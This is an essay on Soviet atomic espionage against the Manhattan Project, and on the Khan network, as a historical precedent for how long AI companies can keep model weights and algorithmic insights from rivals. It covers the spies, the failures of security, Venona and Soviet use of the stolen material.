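# Atomic espionage and the A.Q. Khan network as precedents for the theft of guarded AI capabilities

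## What a weapons secret consists of

A government or company that is the first to hold a dangerous capability usually tries to keep it to itself. Two thefts from the nuclear age give some evidence of how long it can do so. In the 1940s Soviet spies carried to Moscow the bomb design of the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic weapons. In 1975 the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan left the Netherlands with uranium-enrichment designs from URENCO, a British, Dutch and German consortium, and he later sold such designs abroad. These cases could help estimate how long AI companies can keep their own capabilities secret, but any comparison depends on what a thief of weapons secrets gets.

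### Fuel and design

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The weapon's fuel, called fissile material, is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which occurs naturally in usable form. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing this material the most difficult step in building a weapon. The Manhattan Project's spending supports that claim. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), about 60 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, 20 per cent to Hanford, which made plutonium, and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Ord also points out that these shares understate the designers'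 contribution, because first-rate scientists were scarce and more money could not have produced many more of them during the war.

A bomb needs a design as well as fissile material. Once enough of the material comes together to start a chain reaction, it heats up, expands and stops reacting before most of it has fissioned, so the design must bring it together quickly. The simpler design, the gun-type bomb, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The harder one, implosion, uses explosives to compress a core of fissile material. The United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima and used implosion in the Trinity test of July 1945 and at Nagasaki.

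The fuel for a weapon can be made by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variety (or isotope) needed for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to low levels for reactor fuel or to high levels for weapons. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight, which is slow and expensive. Plutonium is made in a nuclear reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the spent fuel, but the fuel is so radioactive that they need heavy shielding and remote handling, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains.

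The uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb are difficult in different ways. According to Ord, the American uranium bomb was conceptually simple but cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb. Plutonium was cheaper to get, but it starts reacting too early for a gun-type bomb, so the designers had to use implosion, which nobody had done before.

A gas centrifuge, used in the uranium route, is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast with a uranium gas inside. The spin pushes the heavier uranium-238 outward a little more strongly than the uranium-235, so the machine can deliver one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. A single centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers link many into a cascade, with machines in series to raise the enrichment and machines in parallel to raise the quantity. A cascade that makes reactor fuel can go on to make weapons fuel.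 It is also easy to hide. Wood and colleagues note that a centrifuge plant draws little power, leaks almost no gas and can look like any other industrial building.

### The layers of a secret

Much besides knowledge of physics separated the United States from other countries after 1945, and some of it was far easier to transfer than the rest. Yet Americans often debated "the atomic secret" as though a single fact separated countries with a bomb from those without. Scientists disputed this from the start. The historian Wellerstein (2008) recounts their argument that the bomb rested on "facts of nature" open to researchers anywhere, which was a fair point about the physics.

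One part of a weapons secret is the knowledge that the weapon is possible. Ord compares a government considering a bomb programme in the early 1940s to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays and only a high enough bid wins anything, since it might spend a fortune and get no weapon. Hiroshima removed that doubt without any need for espionage, and the Soviet Union enlarged its programme immediately afterwards. Even secrecy could give away some of this knowledge. In 1940, Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had stopped appearing in the journals.

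Knowing which route works is valuable even without the technical details. Soviet physicists learned only in 1943, through espionage, that plutonium could fuel a bomb. They had also calculated, wrongly, that a reactor could not run on natural uranium. That same year, spies reported that the Americans and British were working on such reactors. The news would have fitted in a sentence, but it led the physicists to reconsider their assumptions, and they found a workable layout themselves almost at once.

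The American government published part of this layer itself. Within a week of Hiroshima it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted a clear line between what its veterans could and could not discuss. The censors had meant to omit a sentence about a reactor problem, but it appeared in the first printing and they cut it from the second. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem mattered.

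The weapon design is longer but still fits in an envelope. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from the Soviet case, notes that Moscow received the implosion design from two separate spies, which gave it some assurance that the design was not American disinformation. The engineering data, which explains how to build the plants that make the fuel, takes up more room. The spies delivered reports on isotope separation and plant designs for Oak Ridge. The essay estimates that they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material in all.

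Atomic spies passed on a few physical items. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235, and David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, handed over part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. A laboratory could use Nunn May's sample to check its own measurements against the real substance, though the sample was far too small to fuel anything.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Khan left with contact information for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge components and materials. Such a list is easy to overlook beside a set of blueprints, but a buyer who has it knows which companies already make the parts, and may never have to learn how to make them.

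The remaining part is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing or by working beside experts and that documents do not fully convey. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do and few can explain. Carrigan (2007) gives a nuclear example in *Learning to build the bomb*. Iran had the materials and plenty of information for its centrifuges, but many of them went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to technicians who assembled the parts with bare hands and left traces of sweat and skin on them. Iran lost a number of machines, and probably some weeks, in finding the cause.

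The gloves are a slightly odd example of tacit knowledge, because "wear gloves" is very easy to write down. Mackenzie and Spinardi's definition, which Carrigan quotes, covers both knowledge that nobody has put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can. A well-placed spy who knew what to ask could have stolen the rule about gloves. But to get a designer's judgement about which small change will ruin a weapon, a recipient usually has to hire the designer or train a new one.

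Documents can contain the knowledge that a weapon is feasible, the route to building one, the design, the engineering data and the supplier list, but not samples or the deeper sort of tacit knowledge. A recipient who has stolen every document still has to make the fissile material.

Americans disagreed about which of these to guard. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book on the subject, describes the main positions. President Truman told his secretary of state in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed international control of the material, which would make secrecy about the ideas unnecessary. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all data on making atomic weapons or fissile material, regardless of who had produced the data.

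Wellerstein thinks the secrecy system overvalues written information. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), he said that explicit information is rarely sufficient, and that countries' success or failure in getting the bomb usually has other causes, such as politics, cost, allies and saboteurs. The best case he could make for secrecy was that it may add expense and delay, and that delay gives diplomacy time to work. He thought this argument was not crazy, but hard to establish. The argument about delay is the one that matters most to anyone who hopes to guard a capability for a few years rather than forever.

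### What an AI company guards

An AI company has a different mix of things to lose. The most obvious is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. With enough computing power, a copy works like the original. Wellerstein's one exception to his rule about paper was the computer virus, whose written code is the finished technology, and weights come close to that. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that whoever holds the weight file of a leading model can run and adapt it without further research. To get something comparable, the nuclear spies would have had to steal a finished warhead that Moscow could duplicate at will.

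Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They resemble the bomb design and the engineering data, and they vary as much in size. An insight may be a trick that a researcher can explain in a few sentences or a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. The more valuable insights are not always the larger ones. The study's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough that someone could let it slip in a chat at a party. Insights matter because they let developers get more from every other resource. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

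To use a stolen insight, a recipient still needs data, engineers and compute (the chips and processing power that train and run AI models). Suppose a thief had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model using people's judgements of its answers, before its inventors published it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the thief would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Compute thus plays roughly the role that fissile material played for nuclear weapons, because it is physical, expensive and impossible to memorise. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concedes that AI does not obviously require a vast effort to purify rare materials, so the comparison is loose. The essay finds a closer parallel in tacit knowledge. Researchers speak of "taste", a sense of which problems are worth working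 on, which they acquire over years beside more experienced colleagues.

Model outputs have no good nuclear counterpart, because AI companies sell the public access to their models and nobody did that with warheads. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, transfers some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. It has legitimate uses, but it can also be a way to copy a competitor. *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models*, in the trade publication PYMNTS, reports Google's warning that attackers with legitimate access to a model use it to develop their own faster and at lower cost. Rivals can also learn what is possible from a product on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as an idea that outsiders easily noticed and reproduced.

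### Two dates

Containment time is the time from when a holder first has a guarded capability until a rival or outsider has it in working form. The theft of a design does not by itself end containment. In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the implosion bomb. This was before the Trinity test, on 16 July, showed that the bomb worked. If containment ended with the theft, the United States would never have had a monopoly on the design. But the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until August 1949, so the containment time was just over four years.

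Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains why the Soviet Union could not build a bomb as soon as it had the plans. It first had to build an entire nuclear industry and reinvent practices that the Americans had worked out for themselves. Stolen model weights could be usable very soon after the theft if the thief already has the machines to run them. Using a stolen insight takes at least as long as building the technique into a new model, which a thief without compute may never be able to do.

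Containment can also end without theft, when a rival discovers the same capability independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include independent discovery in what they call an insight's shelf life, which they think may be weeks for some innovations and years for others. This possibility makes the effect of atomic espionage hard to measure. The American monopoly lasted four years *with* spies inside the Manhattan Project. The spies' contribution is the time between the Soviet test in August 1949 and the date the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without them, which historians can only estimate.

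## How spies took the Manhattan Project's secrets and why security missed them

Klaus Fuchs had been spying for at least three years when he handed over the implosion design in June 1945, and investigators took another four years to identify him. Most of the other atomic spies worked much as he did. They had ordinary jobs on the bomb project, passed on what those jobs let them see, and usually stopped when they moved to other work. All of them were insiders, meaning they had authorised access to the secrets they passed on, and none broke into a laboratory.

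### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs's father, a German Lutheran pastor who became a Quaker, taught him to follow his conscience. As a student Fuchs joined the Social Democrats, then left them for the Communist Party because he thought they had failed to oppose Hitler's rise. When the Nazis took power in 1933, he fled to Britain. He took a doctorate at Bristol and worked in Edinburgh under Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics. By 1941 he had joined the physicist Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham to work on Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project, though he didn't know at first what the work was.

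Fuchs volunteered to spy. In his confession, excerpted in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he said he decided to inform the Soviet Union once he learned the purpose of the work, and made contact through a member of the Communist Party. A summary of his file at the British National Archives dates this to 1942, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Spy Who Changed the World*, he confessed in January 1950 to nine years of espionage, which would mean he started in 1941.

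In Britain, Klaus Fuchs met Ursula Beurton, a fellow German communist who worked for Soviet intelligence. In a passage from Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, she recalled that they never spent more than half an hour together. Two minutes would have been enough, but she thought a short walk looked less suspicious than parting at once.

The British authorities knew in 1941 that Gestapo reports had named Fuchs as a communist, but they had no way to check the charge, and the Gestapo was not a neutral source. The file on him at MI5, Britain's security service, contained no reliable evidence of communism, according to *How Oppenheimer's atomic bomb secrets were really stolen by Soviet Russia* (Walton, 2023). MI5 knew that Fuchs was anti-Nazi, but not that he was pro-Soviet. He got his clearance in 1941 and became a British citizen the next year.

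Britain had another chance to investigate Fuchs in 1943, when it agreed to pool its atomic work with the United States and prepared to send scientists there. General Groves insisted that the British clear them first. MI5 had one day to review Fuchs's case. Some of its specialists in communist infiltration were suspicious of him, but the project was urgent and the inquiry went no further. The British cleared him largely because they had found nothing against him. The Americans accepted this assurance without asking what it was based on because, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later explained, the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation.

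In December 1943 Fuchs began work in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium for which engineers were building a huge plant at Oak Ridge. He was one of three British scientists with access to every part of the research at Columbia University, and he helped to design the plant's control system. His courier was now Harry Gold, an American who carried his papers to Soviet officials in the city. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, explains that security officers watched both the weapons scientists and the Soviet diplomats, so a meeting between the two would have been conspicuous, but nobody was watching Gold. When Gold had trouble making contact, Fuchs's sister Kristel Heineman, who lived in Massachusetts, helped him.

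In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos and joined the Theoretical Division under the physicist Hans Bethe. Bethe called him one of the most valuable men in the division and said he "knew everything we did". Bethe also told the FBI that Fuchs never tried to draw confidential information out of his colleagues, and hardly needed to. They thought he was quiet and helpful. He often lent his Buick to Richard Feynman, who drove it to Albuquerque to visit his wife in hospital.

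Fuchs gave Gold written, quantitative data on gaseous diffusion and the weapons work. In the statement he signed in 1950, extracted in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had at first meant to tell the Russians only that work on a bomb was going on. When they asked for details, he supplied them. He described giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb's design as "the worst I have done".

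He went back to Britain in June 1946 and soon became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's main atomic research centre. He kept spying there, passing on British work and what he remembered of American plans. In November 1947 he returned to Washington as a British delegate to a conference where the three wartime partners discussed which of their atomic secrets to declassify, including many he had already given to the Soviets.

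At Harwell he began to doubt Soviet policy and to hold back some information. He handed over material for the last time in February or March 1949. By his own account, he missed one meeting because he was ill and decided not to go to the next. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* raises the possibility that he had found out about an investigation.

That summer, Soviet cables that American codebreakers had decrypted pointed to Fuchs. MI5 opened an investigation in September and sent James Skardon to interrogate him. Skardon could not reveal how MI5 knew. He told Fuchs that if the spy was not him, it "could only be his twin brother", and repeatedly let him believe that he could keep his post if he confessed. Fuchs denied everything at first, but he confessed in January 1950 and dictated a full statement on the 27th.

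The police arrested him within days. On 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum under the Official Secrets Act, and he served nine before moving to East Germany. The case against him rested entirely on his confession. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), by the British government's historians, the arrest led to the suspension of atomic talks between Britain, the United States and Canada, although the wider alliance survived.

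### The other spies

Theodore Hall is the only other spy historians usually rank with Fuchs. He graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to help. He could see the implosion work from his junior post on the plutonium bomb. A Soviet cable of May 1945 also reported information from him on isotope separation. He left Los Alamos after the war and went to graduate school.

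David Greenglass, the Army machinist who gave Moscow part of a triggering mechanism, saw much less of the project. From 1944 he made moulds for the explosive charges of the implosion bomb. He did not know what they were for until his wife told him, and she had heard it from people working for Soviet intelligence who wanted to recruit him. Greenglass sketched the moulds and later the bomb itself, and listed colleagues who might be willing to spy.

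The Joint Committee doubted that Greenglass's drawings were worth much compared with Fuchs's data. Greenglass was not a scientist, and when a Soviet officer asked him for a formula used in the explosive charges, he could not supply it. When Gold later offered to visit Greenglass on a second trip to New Mexico, Gold's Soviet superior told him not to bother. Still, Greenglass could confirm parts of Fuchs's account, and he may have known practical details of the moulds that a theorist like Fuchs did not.

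Alan Nunn May, the British physicist who handed over the uranium sample, worked in Canada from January 1943. He visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems engineers had solved in building the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Soviet officers in Ottawa knew he was a communist and sought him out. Shortly before the war ended, he gave them the samples and an overall report on atomic energy. He later claimed that most of what he had written was about to become public anyway. The Joint Committee did not believe him, because he had access to far more than anyone had published even by 1951. He received a ten-year sentence.

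Wellerstein thinks the focus on Los Alamos in this history exaggerates its importance at the expense of Oak Ridge. Several spies passed on information about the production of fissile material. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge. George Koval, an American whom the Army drafted into the project, worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. In Dayton, Ohio, he worked on the initiator, the component that starts the chain reaction, and he gave the GRU information on it and on plutonium production. He later left for the Soviet Union. After he died in 2006, Russia's defence ministry announced that the initiator of the first Soviet bomb had followed his specifications, and Vladimir Putin made him a Hero of Russia. The ministry had an obvious reason to exaggerate his role, but it is unlikely to have invented him.

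Oscar Seborer's contribution is harder to judge. He was an engineering student who joined the Army in 1942, worked at Oak Ridge and reached Los Alamos in December 1944. There he worked in a group that developed the circuits for firing the bomb's detonators, and he helped prepare the Trinity test. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) used FBI files and notes on Soviet archives to identify him as a spy. According to an FBI informant, the man who had passed on Seborer's material wrote that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But in 1947 officials in Moscow wrote that Seborer's spy group had hardly been used.

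Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have given more to the GRU before the KGB, the Soviet security service (which had other names during the war), took charge of him. The Soviet government awarded him a medal in 1964. The laboratory's records do not support a newspaper's 2020 claim that he probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr (2020), in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, found that he would have known a good deal about the firing circuit but only a little about the rest of the bomb, while Fuchs knew as much about the implosion bomb as anyone.

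### How much they took, and how few they were

The estimate that spies passed Moscow about 10,000 pages comes from a 2009 book by Haynes, Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who had copied extracts from the agency's files. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) provides a partial check by reconstructing the case of Clarence Hiskey. Hiskey, a chemist on the project in New York and then Chicago, worked for a GRU officer named Arthur Adams.

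A delivery from Adams reached Moscow in June 1944 with about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of the GRU forwarded another 3,869 pages from Adams to an official who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. Hiskey probably supplied most of this material, though some may have come from another source in Chicago. Nearly 5,000 pages had passed through one officer by the summer of 1944, before Fuchs or Hall had sent anything from Los Alamos. A total of 10,000 pages is quite believable, and may be low if the 2009 count leaves out some of the GRU's material.

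*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also puts the spies at less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees, which is correct by a wide margin. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian projects, so 0.1 per cent would be 200 spies. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Nunn May, McNutt, Koval, Seborer and Hiskey make eight, and another dozen still unknown would bring the share to only 0.01 per cent.

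But most of those 200,000 people had nothing worth stealing. Many did not know their work had anything to do with a bomb, and few had the training to understand or describe the main secrets. The committee thought only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance. If that group numbered 300, three spies would have been 1 per cent of it. The Soviet services seem to have understood this, since they ignored ordinary employees and concentrated on a few people with access. They were also lucky that Fuchs and Hall both came to them.

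### Why they did it

Intelligence officers often sort the motives of spies into money, ideology, coercion and ego. Ideology motivated most of the atomic spies. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Nunn May had all been communists or active in communist groups before they had access to secrets. Wartime spies risked decades in prison or death, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that few people would take that risk for purely selfish reasons.

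The decision to spy was also easier because the Soviet Union was an ally against Hitler. Nunn May seems to have told himself that an ally deserved help and that scientists ought to share their findings. An acquaintance suggested to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that passing information to an ally was acceptable, but Oppenheimer replied that it was still treason.

Every day, Fuchs had to deceive people he liked. He said in his confession that he had used Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments, which he called a "controlled schizophrenia". In one he could be a good friend and colleague, and the other would step in if he came near to giving himself away. He also said his conscience had reawakened and that he now rejected much of what he had believed.

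The remorse may have been sincere, but Fuchs adjusted it to his audience. After his release he met KGB officers in a Moscow restaurant and told them that bourgeois ideology had led him astray and he had since corrected himself.

Hall gave a different reason, saying in the 1990s that he had worried about an American monopoly of the bomb. Wellerstein is suspicious of this, since it was easier to say in old age than in 1944, and he suspects that a clever 19-year-old's ego had a lot to do with it. But Vassiliev's notes on the KGB's files give Hall some support. They record that he explained his spying at the time by saying that the Soviet Union should not have to face "blackmail" at a peace conference. The notes also count against his later claim that he had originally wanted only to tell Moscow that the bomb project existed, because in 1944 he said that the Soviet Union should keep up with the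 progress of "experiments and construction". The balance of power was not his only concern, since he was also a communist who thought the Soviet Union was the only country fit to have such a weapon.

Family ties helped draw people into spying and made it harder for them to stop. Greenglass's sister Ethel had married Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a Soviet spy ring in New York, and the couple helped to recruit him through his wife. Seborer belonged to a group that included two of his brothers. A spy whose relatives were also spies could not easily confess without sending them to prison. Greenglass still confessed and testified against his sister and her husband, who were both executed in the electric chair.

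Soviet officers used money more to keep agents than to attract them. They routinely pressed small sums on people who had volunteered out of conviction. Nunn May had to take 500 dollars. Fuchs later accepted small amounts too, and told a KGB courier that he took the money to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that the KGB used payment to bind its agents morally.

The payments were far too small to explain why the spies took the risk. But a scientist who had accepted cash could no longer claim, to himself or a court, that he was only sharing ideas with an ally, and Moscow could use the payment to blackmail him. Money may have mattered more to Greenglass, who willingly took 850 dollars. The Joint Committee thought it may have been a distinct factor in his case. The KGB gave him another 5,000 dollars in 1950 to flee the country, but he stayed.

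Harry Gold was not especially radical and would not take much money. Wellerstein, drawing on a biography by Allen Hornblum, describes him as a lonely man who wanted approval. Soviet officers got years of dangerous work out of him by encouraging him. His need for approval was a poor basis for a secret network, because when the FBI caught him in 1950, he wanted the agents to like him too and told them everything.

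### Why security missed them

The Manhattan Project's internal history said in 1944 that investigators had detected some attempts at spying, but that quick action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". It praised the skill of the Army's agents, who had posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers, and one of whom had worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found the passage on a page that officials had accidentally left out when they declassified the rest of the history.

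The claim was wrong when they made it, but the mistake was understandable. They could count only the attempts that investigators had detected, and they took the small number as evidence that little had got out. Adams's thousands of pages reached Moscow that same year, and Fuchs had been meeting Gold in New York. Security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail throughout the war but did not catch a single spy.

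Army investigators did find Hiskey, but even then they could do little about him. After a tip in 1944 that he was a communist, they saw him with Adams. They broke into Adams's hotel room and found notes on the project. The Army then called Hiskey, a reserve officer, to active duty and posted him to northern Canada. An investigator searched his luggage on the way and found seven pages of top-secret notes. This was enough for a prosecution or a court martial, but either would have drawn attention to a project that was still secret, so the Army left him where he was.

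The FBI was by now watching Adams, but the Army did not want him in court either. In the autumn of 1944, while under surveillance, Adams carried a heavy suitcase containing his last collection of material on the bomb to the Soviet acting consul's car. He evaded surveillance in January 1946 and got back to the Soviet Union. After the war, prosecutors could not use their best evidence because agents had obtained it through illegal searches. Hiskey denied until his death that he had been a spy.

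Preventing Soviet espionage was only one aim of the Manhattan Project's security system, and not the one that most concerned its chief, General Groves. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports Wellerstein's view that the system failed only against the Soviet Union. In his account, it largely succeeded in keeping the bomb from Germany and Japan, stopping scientists from seeing the whole project, and preventing politicians and the public from learning that it existed.

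Groves was particularly afraid that Congress would discover the size of his budget and cut it off, or put the project's leaders through hostile investigations after the war. He later told a congressional hearing that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions more than on disloyalty. Looking for people who talked too much was poorly suited to finding Fuchs, who talked very little.

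Responsibility for finding spies was also split between the Army, which ran the project's security, and the FBI, which knew more about American communists but had no authority to investigate project staff until 1947. The two agencies disliked each other. According to the Joint Committee, the Army had to spread its effort thinly because it was trying to hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan. That meant watching tens of thousands of people who knew almost nothing, which left less time for the few hundred who knew a great deal.

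Better background checks would have helped with Greenglass, who had joined the Young Communist League at 16, but in other cases the Army knew about a scientist's politics and employed him anyway. Former professors described Hiskey to Army investigators as "an out-and-out Red", and he still went to work on sensitive research.

The Army had reasons for this. Many of the best physicists had sympathised with communism in the 1930s, often because they saw it as the strongest opposition to fascism, and the project could not easily do without them. Oppenheimer had been a sympathiser until 1943, and his wife, brother and former girlfriend had all belonged to the Communist Party. Walton considers it beyond doubt that he was not a Soviet agent and that Soviet intelligence chiefs were frustrated at their failure to recruit him. A rule that excluded Hiskey for his politics would probably have excluded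 Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, as well.

The refugees presented a different difficulty. Investigators could not go to Germany during the war to ask about Fuchs, who had spent most of his life there. Excluding the British contingent would have avoided the problem, but the Joint Committee reported that American scientists almost unanimously believed the bomb would have taken materially longer without their British and Canadian colleagues.

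The project's main internal defence was compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what they needed for their own work. It was effective against most employees. Greenglass made parts for the bomb but did not know it was a bomb until his wife told him. But some people had to understand how the parts fit together, including those in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. According to Oppenheimer, the British mission had access to all information and reports, even in areas where it played no direct part. Compartmentalisation reduced the number of people who could betray the whole design, but Fuchs was still one of them.

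Even the narrower compartments leaked. Greenglass became foreman of a machine shop and picked up information well beyond his own duties.

Fuchs was also known for following security rules scrupulously and watching what he said around people without clearance. He avoided talking about politics, but not so completely that anyone noticed. The Joint Committee recommended putting the vetting of people ahead of fences and document controls. This is sensible, but a vetting officer at Los Alamos might have seen only a hard-working bachelor who followed the rules.

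### The decrypted cables

Investigators eventually identified Fuchs from messages that Soviet intelligence officers had sent about him. Officers in New York and Washington reported to Moscow by telegram, and the US government kept copies. The senders turned the text into numbers with a codebook, then encrypted the numbers with a one-time pad, a list of random digits that only the sender and recipient have. This method is unbreakable in theory as long as nobody uses the same digits twice. But Soviet staff made a procedural error with the pads that left many messages up to 1945 open to attack, according to *The Venona Intercepts*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

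The Army began the work, later codenamed Venona, in February 1943. It did not expect to find spies. The aim was to read Soviet diplomatic traffic, and the codebreakers did not know at first that some of the messages belonged to the KGB. The NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) traces how slowly it went:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1943 | Army codebreakers start to sort the telegrams |
| November 1944 | They make the first break into the KGB's cipher |
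| December 1946 | Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reads a 1944 message that lists leading Manhattan Project scientists |
| About September 1947 | The Army tells the FBI |
| October 1948 | Regular work with the FBI begins |
| Summer 1949 | Investigators identify Fuchs |

Some of the delay was technical, because the codebreakers had to reconstruct the Soviet codebook piece by piece and went back to the same message many times as they recovered more of it. Some of the delay was bureaucratic, since Gardner had read the list of scientists about nine months before the Army told the FBI anything.

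Decrypting a message did not reveal who the spy was, because the KGB used cover names. Investigators had to compare each message with what they knew about people's jobs, movements and families. One message gave the name of agent LIBERAL's wife as "Ethel", which helped to identify Julius Rosenberg. Hall's cover name, MLAD, means "youngster". The background and movements of the agent known first as REST and then as CHARLES matched Fuchs's.

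Investigators settled on Fuchs in the summer of 1949, too late to protect the bomb's secrets. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August. Moscow learned about Venona that year from Kim Philby, its agent in British intelligence, but it could not recall telegrams that the Americans had already collected.

After Fuchs confessed, the investigation depended much less on codebreaking. He helped the FBI identify Gold, who admitted his part in May 1950 and led agents to Greenglass in June. By July the FBI had arrested Julius Rosenberg. Gold could lead agents from Fuchs to Greenglass because the KGB had sent him to collect papers from both men on a single trip to New Mexico. Otherwise its officers kept their agents apart, and Fuchs, Nunn May and Greenglass probably did not know about one another.

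Other spies were discovered without Venona. Nunn May was exposed within months, because Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with documents that revealed a spy ring. Seborer remained unknown until 1955, four years after he had sailed for Europe, when an FBI informant in the American Communist Party heard about him from the lawyer who had been his go-between. In 1951 the Joint Committee named only three people who had definitely passed on atomic information while working on the project: Fuchs, Nunn May and Greenglass. It left out Hall, Koval, McNutt and Seborer, and treated the allegations against Hiskey as unproven.

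One decrypted Soviet cable gave Hall's true name, so analysts could match him to his cover name, and by the early 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done. But the government could not use the cable in open court without revealing that it could read Soviet traffic. A secret hearing would not have helped, because American courts could not convict on evidence the defence never saw. Prosecutors therefore needed a confession or a witness. Unlike Fuchs, Hall admitted nothing when agents questioned him. He had also used a different courier, so Gold could not testify against him. Since Hall no longer worked on weapons, the FBI left him alone. He acknowledged what he had done after the US government released the cables in 1995, but nobody charged him.

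The FBI faced a similar choice over Seborer. A full investigation might have exposed its informant, who was reporting on the American Communist Party's leaders and their dealings with Moscow, so agents made only cautious inquiries. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015, and a representative of the Russian security service attended his funeral.

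## What the Soviet project did with the stolen material

Moscow received its first important document about the bomb in October 1941 and made almost no use of it for a year. The MAUD Committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and that Britain could build one in two or three years. Its report persuaded Churchill to go ahead, and a Soviet agent in London passed on a copy. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gives two reasons for the delay. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might exist in three years could not stop it. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the information from his British agents seemed too good.

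Stalin dismissed the early intelligence reports as disinformation meant to draw scarce resources away from the war, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001). Beria's commissariat still prepared a summary of the British work for Stalin in March 1942, and news of German research arrived by another route. In September 1942 Stalin ordered Soviet physicists to resume the uranium research that the invasion had interrupted. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) quotes the order, which gave the physicists until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a bomb was possible.

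The Soviet project started slowly. A February 1943 progress report in the Wilson Center's digital archive lists a new laboratory in Kazan but only a draft design for isotope-separation equipment that was due by 1 January.

### Kurchatov reads the reports

The government put Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist, in charge of the science. He had spent the first part of the war protecting ships from magnetic mines, and he doubted that a country fighting for survival should work on a bomb. After first seeing the intelligence in the autumn of 1942, he wrote in a review that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that the British report was clearly the work of very good physicists.

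The material also changed Kurchatov's mind about which bomb to build. One of the British papers contained a remark that the products of a reactor might replace uranium-235 in a weapon. This sent him back to articles on the new heavy elements that American physicists had published openly in 1940. He had not seen why those articles mattered until he read the stolen material. In March 1943 he proposed what we now call a plutonium bomb, in a note of which he made a single handwritten copy.

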